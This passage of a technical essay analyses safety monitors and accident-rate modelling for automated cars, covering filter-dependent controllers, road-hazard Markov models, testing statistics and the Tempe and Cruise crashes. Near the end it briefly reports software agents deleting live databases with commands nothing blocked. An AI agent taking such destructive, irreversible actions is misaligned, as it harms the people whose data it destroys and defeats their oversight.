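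Finally, the monitor's false alarms could not cause a crash. At stage 5 with doubled traffic, it raised a false alarm in 0.8% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that is about five steps a minute, although several may belong to the same alarm. The count also includes any alarm raised more than 2 seconds before a crash, even if it was an early warning of that crash.

At the two levels with extra vehicles, the false alarm rate was twice as high at stage 5 as at stage 1. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a better controller could make false alarms more dangerous by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, but that prompt the monitor to brake hard partway through.

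### Controllers trained with the monitor switched on

Terrosi and colleagues trained their controller without the monitor. They asked whether training the controller with the monitor's alarms to make it safer would reduce coverage even further. No published experiment seems to have answered this directly, and a repository record lists only six Scopus citations for their paper.

The closest evidence comes from research on safety filters, which check each command before the machine carries it out and replace unsafe commands with safe ones. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 simulated controllers, some with a filter and some without, and tested them with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the controller becomes dependent on it.

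In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how severe this dependence can be. They trained controllers to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight path within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The filter used a model of the drone to predict its movement over the next 20 steps, and changed commands only as much as needed to keep the drone within those limits. In some versions of the training, the controller lost points whenever the filter had to correct it. The highest possible score for following the path was 250.

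| Training method | Average score with the filter | Average score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, weak penalty for corrections | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty 10 times stronger | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty 100 times stronger | 211 | 211 |

With a weak penalty, the controller flew well with the filter but could hardly follow the path without it. With a strong penalty, it kept its score when the researchers removed the filter, but all the controllers broke the limits without it. The task encouraged violations because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have left the area.

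This dependence could affect coverage in the opposite way from what happened in CARLA. A controller that relies on its filter makes many mistakes that the filter can correct, so coverage may look excellent while the controller alone gets worse. A strong penalty discourages only those mistakes, so the ones the filter does not catch could become a larger share of the total, and coverage would fall without the machine becoming less safe. The drone experiment cannot show how large either effect is, because the filter prevented every violation in the final simulated tests, making coverage 100% with every controller.

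Later work has concentrated on whether a filter limits what a controller can learn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that it need not. The proof starts from the largest set of states in which the machine can always stay safe. A perfect filter leaves a command alone if every possible outcome stays inside this set, and otherwise replaces it with one that keeps the machine inside. The filter therefore rules out nothing that a safe controller would need. A controller that learns the best behaviour with this filter, and keeps using the filter afterwards, performs as well in the long run as the best safe controller.

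The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training run starts inside the safe set. These assumptions exclude direct transitions, since a machine inside the set always has a command that keeps it there. A car passing a parked van at 50 km/h is outside the set if somebody could step out within its stopping distance. The theorem does not cover that car, however long it trains.

In practice, engineers have to approximate the perfect filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does so with a trained network that judges whether each command is safe. A controller trained with this filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a simulated drone and a pole balanced on a cart were less steady when the researchers disabled a similar safety device and its penalty.

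Both kinds of experiment support testing the controller and monitor together. Terrosi and colleagues recommend doing this after every change to the controller, although it takes much more work than testing them separately. A company that trains its controller with the monitor switched on also needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the monitor, because the controller may have learned to rely on the old one.

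## Predicting accident rates when the model leaves out direct transitions

Designers want to estimate a car's accident rate long before they have a fleet to test. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and the chip maker Intel have built mathematical models that calculate it from quantities such as how often dangers arise on the road and how often the car overlooks them. The main versions of these models have no direct transition from ordinary driving to an accident. In them, a car with perfect sensors and responses never crashes, so the accident floor is zero by assumption.

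### A motorway drive as six states

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) treats a drive as a series of moves between six states.

| State | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Normal driving | A hazard, seen or overlooked, or a false alarm |
| Hazard seen at once | Normal driving or an accident |
| Hazard overlooked | The car sees it late, it passes, or an accident |
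| Hazard seen late | Normal driving or an accident |
| False alarm | Normal driving or an accident |
| Accident | Nothing, because the calculation stops |

The researchers assumed that the time the car spends in each state follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving in the next second is the same however long the car has been there. They estimated the rates for hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, using only traffic at 100 to 130 km/h. A hazard began whenever two cars would have been less than five seconds from colliding if the front one had braked gently and the rear one had sped up. On average, a hazard lasted about four seconds and the next one began about 18 seconds later. Most were harmless, unlike the warning states in the earlier accident-floor example, which came once in a thousand hours.

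None of the standard curves fitted the recorded times well, and the researchers chose the exponential because it makes the calculation fast. The conference keynote *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) cites a 1975 result by Bev Littlewood that makes the poor fit less of a problem. If accidents are rare, the time until the first one is close to exponential, whatever the distribution of the times spent in the other states.

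The researchers could not tell from the recordings how often a hazard ends in an accident, so they tried a range of values. If the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, it had an almost 2% chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. That miss rate is a hundredth of the 1% they cite from earlier work. The risk was far higher with an imperfect monitor. With a one-in-a-million chance of an accident after each hazard that the car saw at once, the probability over 9,100 hours rose above 80%, because the car meets roughly one and a half million hazards in that time.

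How long a hazard stayed overlooked made no visible difference, because in the model an overlooked hazard has the same fixed chance of ending in an accident whether the car misses it for one second or three. On a real road, however, a fraction of a second can decide whether the car stops in time.

### The accidents that drop out

Popov and colleagues set the accident rate in normal driving to zero, which they call "clearly an extreme scenario". This assumption excludes equipment failures and rare circumstances in which the monitor's rules are not enough to prevent an accident. They present it as a best case because a real car cannot be safer. They also count only severe accidents that the automated car causes, leaving out crashes that are entirely another driver's fault.

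*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to eight driving states, based on whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking or not braking. "Fast" means above 15 metres per second (54 km/h), where a crash between cars is likely to cause severe injuries. "Braking" means slowing by at least 2 m/s², which the researchers use as a sign that a hazard is present. In each braking state, as before, the car may see the hazard at once, overlook it or see it late.

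In the model, only the braking states can lead directly to an accident. In a footnote, the researchers say they omit accidents "that even perfect automation could not avoid" and warn readers to allow for this when comparing the results with accident statistics. In a keynote, Popov says explicitly that the model assumes no direct path from the non-braking states to an accident.

As a result, the model leaves out several kinds of crash. A car waiting at a red light or cruising at a steady speed is not braking, so in the model nobody can hit it from behind, although this was the one kind of crash that Waymo's software could not influence in the Chandler simulations. The model also leaves out the pedestrian behind the van, because it covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. Very close cut-ins are less clear. The model includes a path from a hazard that the car has seen to an accident,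 and the researchers mention cut-ins as an example. But they set the rate on that path to zero when the automation is perfect, which excludes cut-ins where no car could avoid a crash.

The researchers' reason for the assumption is that accidents are much less likely when no hazard is present. This is reasonable for any given minute, but the car spends most of its time in normal driving. Littlewood's result gives the overall accident rate as

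λ = λ₁*P*₁ + λ₂*P*₂ + … + λₙ*P*ₙ

where λᵢ is the accident rate in state *i* and *P*ᵢ is the share of time the car spends there. With the motorway figures from 2022, normal driving takes up about 81% of the time and hazards 19%. A given accident rate in normal driving therefore adds more than four times as much to the total as the same rate during hazards.

### Results over 9,100 hours

The 2025 model takes its rates from a private dataset of people driving on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. In one experiment, the car overlooked one hazard in a thousand but always responded correctly to hazards it saw immediately. Its chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. In another, the car saw every hazard, but its driving policy, which includes the planning software and the safety monitor, failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵. Its chance of a serious accident was about 1.2%, twelve times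 as high.

When Popov and colleagues combined the two kinds of failure, the driving policy's failures after timely detection still dominated, because a badly handled late detection requires two failures on the same hazard, which is much rarer. They also found that improving the sensors would help most for fast driving between intersections. The model is mainly useful for comparisons like these, which designers can use to decide where extra reliability is worthwhile.

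The absolute figures are less trustworthy, because the published rates ignore how often each move occurred. For example, drivers who were crossing an intersection fast without braking continued onto the open road, still fast and not braking, 2,599 times. They started to brake while still moving fast in the intersection only twice. Yet the first move has a rate of 948 per hour and the second 1,800, because each rate depends only on how quickly drivers made the move when they made it. If the moves compete at those rates, the modelled car brakes in the intersection almost twice as often as it drives on. The researchers acknowledge the disparity in an appendix and say they ignore it initially.

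In the driving-policy experiment, the chance of any accident, serious or minor, was just over 3%. If the failure rate of 10⁻⁵ applies to each hour spent braking, the modelled car must be braking for about a third of its driving time, far more than a real car does. The model therefore probably overstates the accidents that begin with a hazard, while it leaves out the direct ones.

### Putting the direct path back

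Restoring the missing path takes one extra number, the rate *d* of direct transitions per hour. If they occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*dT*)

For *T* = 9,100 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ gives a probability of 0.9% and a rate of 10⁻⁵ gives 8.7%. The last two columns of the table combine these probabilities with the two results from the 2025 model, assuming that every direct transition is a serious accident.

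| Direct transitions per hour | Chance from direct transitions alone | With the perception failures | With the driving-policy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.09% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.8% |

At 10⁻⁶, direct transitions account for about nine tenths of the risk to the car with imperfect perception, so eliminating every perception failure would lower its chance of a serious accident only from 1.0% to 0.9%. At 10⁻⁵, the two cars have nearly the same chance of a serious accident.

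Leaving out direct transitions can also change how the car compares with human drivers. Popov and colleagues take 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the average for German drivers. A 1.2% chance of an accident over 9,100 hours is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the car with the faulty driving policy seems to be seven or eight times safer. But only the human figure includes accidents that nobody could have avoided. If *d* were 10⁻⁵, the car's accident rate would be slightly higher than the human average.

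The researchers varied their parameters to see which ones matter, but this cannot show how much a path matters if the model leaves it out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave a similar warning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* about predicting a system's reliability from its parts. A model used for such predictions usually comes from the design, so it assumes that the system moves between states as the designer planned and omits anything the specification left out. Strigini also co-wrote both road-hazard papers.

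### Three million hours without an accident

If accidents happen at a rate λ, the chance of driving *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need enough accident-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

*T* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives the 3 million hours mentioned earlier, or about three and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night. A single accident during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. The car also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A car whose true rate is half the target completes the 3 million hours without an accident only 22% of the time, and one whose true rate is a tenth of the target does so 74% of the time.

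For the path through warning states, testers can use the earlier shortcut of measuring *h* and 1 − *c* separately. Suppose *h* is one per thousand hours and the monitor may fail at most once in a thousand warnings. Ten thousand hours of driving would give a rough value for *h*, and 3,000 successful rescues in a row would show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails less than once in a thousand warnings.

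This saves time only if testers can stage the warnings on a test track or in a simulator. Waiting for 3,000 warnings on the road would take the same 3 million hours. The 2025 paper similarly notes that data that would establish the accident rate directly would give a less certain answer if used to estimate the model's parameters instead. The staged warnings must also have the same mix as real ones, since a monitor's coverage depends on the situations in which the controller fails.

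In a direct transition, the safety monitor has no chance to prevent the accident, so testers have no rescues to measure. They could stage such an accident by sending a dummy out in front of the car inside its stopping distance, but the car would hit it every time, and the test would not show how often this happens on the road. For a known danger, such as people stepping out from behind vans, they could count how often it happens and estimate what share of those people step out too close to the car. They cannot do this for routes to an accident that nobody has thought of, so only accident-free driving provides evidence about all the routes at once.

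Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They considered an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and then watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀)

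A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. Civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and it would take 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing to establish an even chance of another 10⁹. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost that confident in the system before testing begins.

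Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier failure-free hours may not apply to the changed program.

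*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same kind of arithmetic to cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without causing a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 mph. To measure a rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

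Large fleets have since covered such distances in commercial service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The published figures imply three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 11 million hours of driving. Three crashes in that time put the rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence. Since the accident floor cannot exceed the overall rate, the bottom two rows of the table above are too pessimistic for this fleet.

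The bound applies to the average of many software versions on city streets without much snow. Waymo's count could be slightly low because it omits cases for which the company has not obtained a police report. This evidence also came from driving among the public, which exposed people to the risk that testing before release should have ruled out.

Companies usually limit that risk by starting with a few cars and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Popov and colleagues cite Bishop and others, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and argue that it is unavoidable, because any claim of very high reliability has a real chance of being wrong.

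### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from the design could reduce the driving needed if engineers could express that evidence as a prior belief. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible accident rate, which is hard to justify. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁷". The method takes every prior that fits this statement, updates each with the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

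Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is below a higher limit *p*. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above *p*, where a bad car has its best chance of passing the test unnoticed. After *T* accident-free hours, their confidence that the rate is below *p* is at least

θe^(−ε*T*) / (θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*))

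With ε = 10⁻⁷ and *p* = 10⁻⁶, this gives the following requirements:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Accident-free hours needed for 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

Engineers who are only 50% sure save no driving compared with the simple calculation. Those who are 90% sure save almost three quarters of it, but they need a good reason for that belief. Rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could justify it for the dangers they cover. For direct transitions, the engineers would have to be confident that no other route to an accident exists, which is very hard to know for a new design.

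Popov objects that the method treats all driving alike. A fleet might build up safe hours on motorways, then move to streets lined with parked vans, where it has little experience. Popov's alternative uses a separate accident rate for each set of conditions and estimates how often the car meets each set. In an invented example with five sets of conditions and 500 miles of driving, the conservative method was slightly more optimistic than this alternative when there were no accidents. After two accidents, it was so pessimistic that Popov considers it of little use. The example is small, but the objection applies to any single accident rate, including the *d* in the table above.

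### Testing difficult scenarios

Scenario-based testing tries to reduce the amount of driving needed by concentrating on difficult situations. Testers divide a car's operating conditions into types of scenario, such as cut-ins or crossing pedestrians, and run selected examples of each in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Zhao and colleagues compared this with sampling scenarios as they occur in ordinary driving, and proved that neither approach is always better at finding faults.

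Suppose a fault appears in only one type of scenario. That type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios on the road, and one in 100 scenarios of that type reveals the fault, so the fault appears in one in a million scenarios overall. Testing 10,000 random scenarios has a 1% chance of finding it. If testers instead divide the 10,000 tests equally among 100 types, this type gets 100 tests and the chance rises to 63%. But if the type made up half of all scenarios, random sampling would give it about 5,000 tests and would be much more likely than equal division to find the fault.

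To turn the results into an accident rate, testers must multiply the failure probability for each type of scenario by how often that type occurs on the road, then add the products. A simulator can show that a car at 50 km/h hits a person who steps out 12 metres ahead, but not how many people will step out like that in a year. If the testers leave out a type of scenario, its accidents are missing from the rate, just as accidents through the direct path are missing from the road-hazard models.

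The simulator also has to match reality. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road, and illustrate this with invented figures. Their simulated car has 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and the real one has 17 in 500, a difference too large to pass their test. The comparison is of little use for rare accidents, because a small sample from the road will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none will appear to match it perfectly. Popov considers missed accidents the most worrying error in a simulator, and knows of no work on how much risk remains when testers overlook an important scenario.

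## The Tempe and San Francisco crashes

Testers who overlook a scenario may first learn of it from a crash. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software did not account for pedestrians crossing there. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The local police chief said the Tempe collision was difficult to avoid, and consultants hired by Cruise wrote that the taxi's collision might not have been avoidable. Both cars recorded enough data to check these claims.

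### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo SUV and put a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit when Elaine Herzberg, 49, walked across from the left, pushing a bicycle. The NTSB's final report lists how the system classified her and what path it predicted for her.

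| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
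| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Wait ends; alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but it never classified her as one.

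The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The delay was meant to avoid hard stops for false alarms by giving the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the collision within the two limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

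Removing the wait alone would have achieved little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left. The car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. If the braking had also built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, with about a third of the energy of the actual impact.

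A car braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay could have stopped in time if it had started to respond about 2 seconds before the impact. By then the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than 3.5 seconds.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, as it was that night. The companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems after the crash.

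The operator was the last protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

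### Early remarks and later simulations

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said the crash would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or automated, because Herzberg came out of the shadows into the road. Fortune (2018) reported the remark, and KTAR's *Police* (2018) repeated it under a headline saying the crash may have been unavoidable. Moir was relying on video from the car. Phoenix New Times later pointed out that her department's investigation had only just begun.

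The video makes the road look much darker than investigators found it when they visited at the same hour. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although he was going at only 5 mph and presumably knew that somebody would be there. On the video, Herzberg's shoes appear about 2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could still have stopped by braking as hard as possible at about that moment, but a driver who saw only what the video shows would have had no time to react. Moir's conclusion would therefore have been reasonable if the video had been accurate. Radar and lidar depend much less on light, and both had detected Herzberg more than 5 seconds before the impact.

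Volvo simulated what its disabled system would have done, using 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car avoided Herzberg because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a steady speed. The system's stated range for pedestrians went up to only 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time. The NTSB also reports that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

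A track test by Thatcham Research in Britain is better evidence. It used the same model of Volvo, travelling at the same speed, and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018, which keeps an object's history when the classification changes. This version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision.

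The Tempe crash was a missed accident because the car's sensors and brakes were good enough to prevent it with a better rule for using them.

### The first impact in San Francisco

The main account of the San Francisco crash is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a state regulator. It has a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two documents and reached harsher conclusions about the car.

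On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan in the lane to its left set off together from a green light. A woman was crossing against her signal on the far side of the junction. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
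| 5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| 4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | about 15 |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| 1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| 0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | Impact | 18.6 |

Exponent calculated that the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented any contact was 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the woman had just landed 6.55 metres ahead. This was a direct transition for a monitor that responds only to people in its own lane, because it would have had to detect her and command full braking in the same instant.

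A monitor that also tracked the next lane would have had much more time to react. The Nissan hit the woman in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, more than two seconds before the last moment when braking would have helped. Exponent's summary states that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is inconsistent with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

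Braking whenever a vehicle hits somebody nearby would seldom disrupt normal driving, because such collisions are rare. But the software would have to recognise them reliably, and it began to lose track of the woman within a second of the Nissan hitting her. It could have reacted earlier, when the predicted paths first pointed to a collision, but the planning software did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the woman. A rule based on predicted collisions would also cause more unnecessary braking, since people in city traffic often pause between lanes.

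The car's speed also mattered. Koopman points out that it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect the pedestrian.

If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed. Even if it had again taken half a second to command braking, it would have stopped in about 7 metres, assuming the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at 7 m/s². Most human drivers would speed up once a pedestrian had cleared their lane, but she was standing in the road with traffic on both sides.

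Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for reacting to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, and seems to have compared the total with the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. That test is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the original impact, just early enough to stop. Most of Exponent's range of reaction times is slower, so its conclusion holds for most drivers but not for the quickest. Like the driver models in vehicle regulations, the comparison with a human driver is little help in judging what the car itself could have done.

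### Dragged by a safety manoeuvre

The Cruise car ran the woman over and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was following a safety procedure. After a collision, its software chose between an emergency stop and a pull-over, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the front bumper that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

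The car stopped only because her legs were holding back a wheel and the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

A simple rule would have prevented the dragging: after hitting anything that could be a person, stay still until somebody has checked. The car had enough information to follow it. When choosing how to respond to a collision, its software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs the whole time. Remote staff had a video and audio connection within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Exponent, which was cautious about the first impact, wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

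The industry calls the aim of pulling over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term only means a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Pulling over makes sense for a car that has broken down in fast traffic, but it is close to the worst thing a car can do with a person underneath it. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets.

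The earlier accident-rate formula omits this kind of harm. Its last term, *fg*, counts accidents caused by false alarms, but the alarm in San Francisco was genuine. If a monitor responds to real events at a rate of *s* per hour, and each response causes new harm with probability *q*, the formula needs another term, *sq*. Making the monitor faster or more sensitive does not reduce *q*. Engineers have to check that each response is safe in the states where the monitor will use it, including those that follow a collision.

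### Replaying a crash three ways

Both cases suggest a test for any claim that an accident was unpreventable. Investigators rerun the event with a better monitor, then with an earlier action, then with a different speed beforehand. They should call the accident unpreventable only if it still happens every time.

| Event | Better monitor at the last moment | Earlier action | Lower speed beforehand |
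|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Volvo's system avoids it in 17 of 20 simulations | Responding at least 2 seconds before impact prevents it | 25 mph prevents it |
| San Francisco, first impact | Prevents it only with an instant response | Braking when the Nissan hits her prevents it | Holding 13.5 mph prevents it |
| San Francisco, dragging | Staying still prevents it | Waiting for remote staff probably prevents it | Does not apply, since the car had stopped |

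The Tempe entry for speed uses the 25 mph limit that Uber adopted when it resumed testing. At that speed the car needed about 16 metres to stop, even with its slow build-up of braking, and it had 22 metres available. Because it could stop within Uber's braking limits, the software would not have imposed the one-second wait. But a replay counts only if the changed car could still do its job, and 25 mph is very slow for a road with a 45 mph limit. Uber adopted the lower limit for a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where 25 mph was also the legal maximum.

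The columns also show who could have prevented an accident. In San Francisco, a monitor that could only brake in an emergency for people in the car's own lane could not realistically have prevented the first impact, so that impact is part of this monitor's accident floor. Cruise could still have lowered the floor by adding a rule about collisions in the next lane or by making the car approach the crosswalk more cautiously.

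Replays usually assume that everyone else would have moved as recorded, although people react to what a car does. Herzberg looked towards the SUV about a second before it hit her, and she might have moved differently if it had been braking. Replays may also assume, as Volvo did, that the sensors would have worked, even though the failure to interpret sensor data was a large part of what went wrong.

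Hindsight is harder to remove. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) warns that people who know how an event ended overestimate what others could have foreseen. Uber's engineers had six months to improve their software before testing it on a crash they knew in detail. The rule about a Nissan hitting a pedestrian in the next lane is also much easier to think of now that such a crash has happened.

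A partial remedy is to run the new rule on ordinary trips as well and count how often it causes unnecessary braking. Uber could have done this in Tempe, where its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber reported that removing the one-second wait had caused no extra false alarms, but that was at speeds up to 25 mph.

The people who replay crashes in simulation often have a stake in the result. A company whose car has hit somebody benefits if the crash looks unpreventable, while a company that sells a safety system, or has just repaired one, benefits if the crash looks preventable. Volvo simulated its own braking system, and Uber simulated its new software before returning to public roads.

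Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel and Exponent after California suspended its permits. On the night of the crash, a Cruise executive had complained that the company was too afraid to release "an exonerating video". Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM jointly, and Smith (2024) observes that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both firms' reports present the most favourable picture possible.

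The documents are still useful, since the strongest evidence against the car comes from Exponent's own timings. But outsiders can repeat only part of the analysis. Cruise blacked out much of the annex, including most of the section on how the car chooses its response to a collision, to protect business information.

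## Single actions that cannot be undone, in a reactor and in software agents

In both Tempe and San Francisco, the car had a few seconds in which a different response would have prevented the collision. In other accidents, a single permitted action, such as lifting a control rod or sending a command, does the damage immediately. A monitor that reacts to the result is then too late, however good it is. An army reactor in Idaho exploded this way in 1961, and since 2025 software agents have deleted several live databases by running commands that nothing blocked.

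### One control rod in Idaho

The reactor, SL-1, was a prototype for small plants that would power remote radar stations. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were finishing maintenance after the Christmas break. The control rods, which absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction, had to be moved by hand while the men reconnected them to their drive machinery. At 9:01 p.m. the central rod rose much too far and the reactor exploded, killing all three men.

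General Electric took the wreck apart for the Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency then in charge of nuclear power. According to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), the central rod had jammed 20 inches (51 cm) up, while all the others were fully down. The investigators had no proof that somebody had lifted it, but they found no other explanation that fitted the evidence. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* describes how they had men of different strengths try to lift weighted rods in a mock-up. The men could raise the rod fast enough to cause the accident. Nobody knows why one of the crew would have lifted the central rod, although the laboratory notes that it had a history of sticking.

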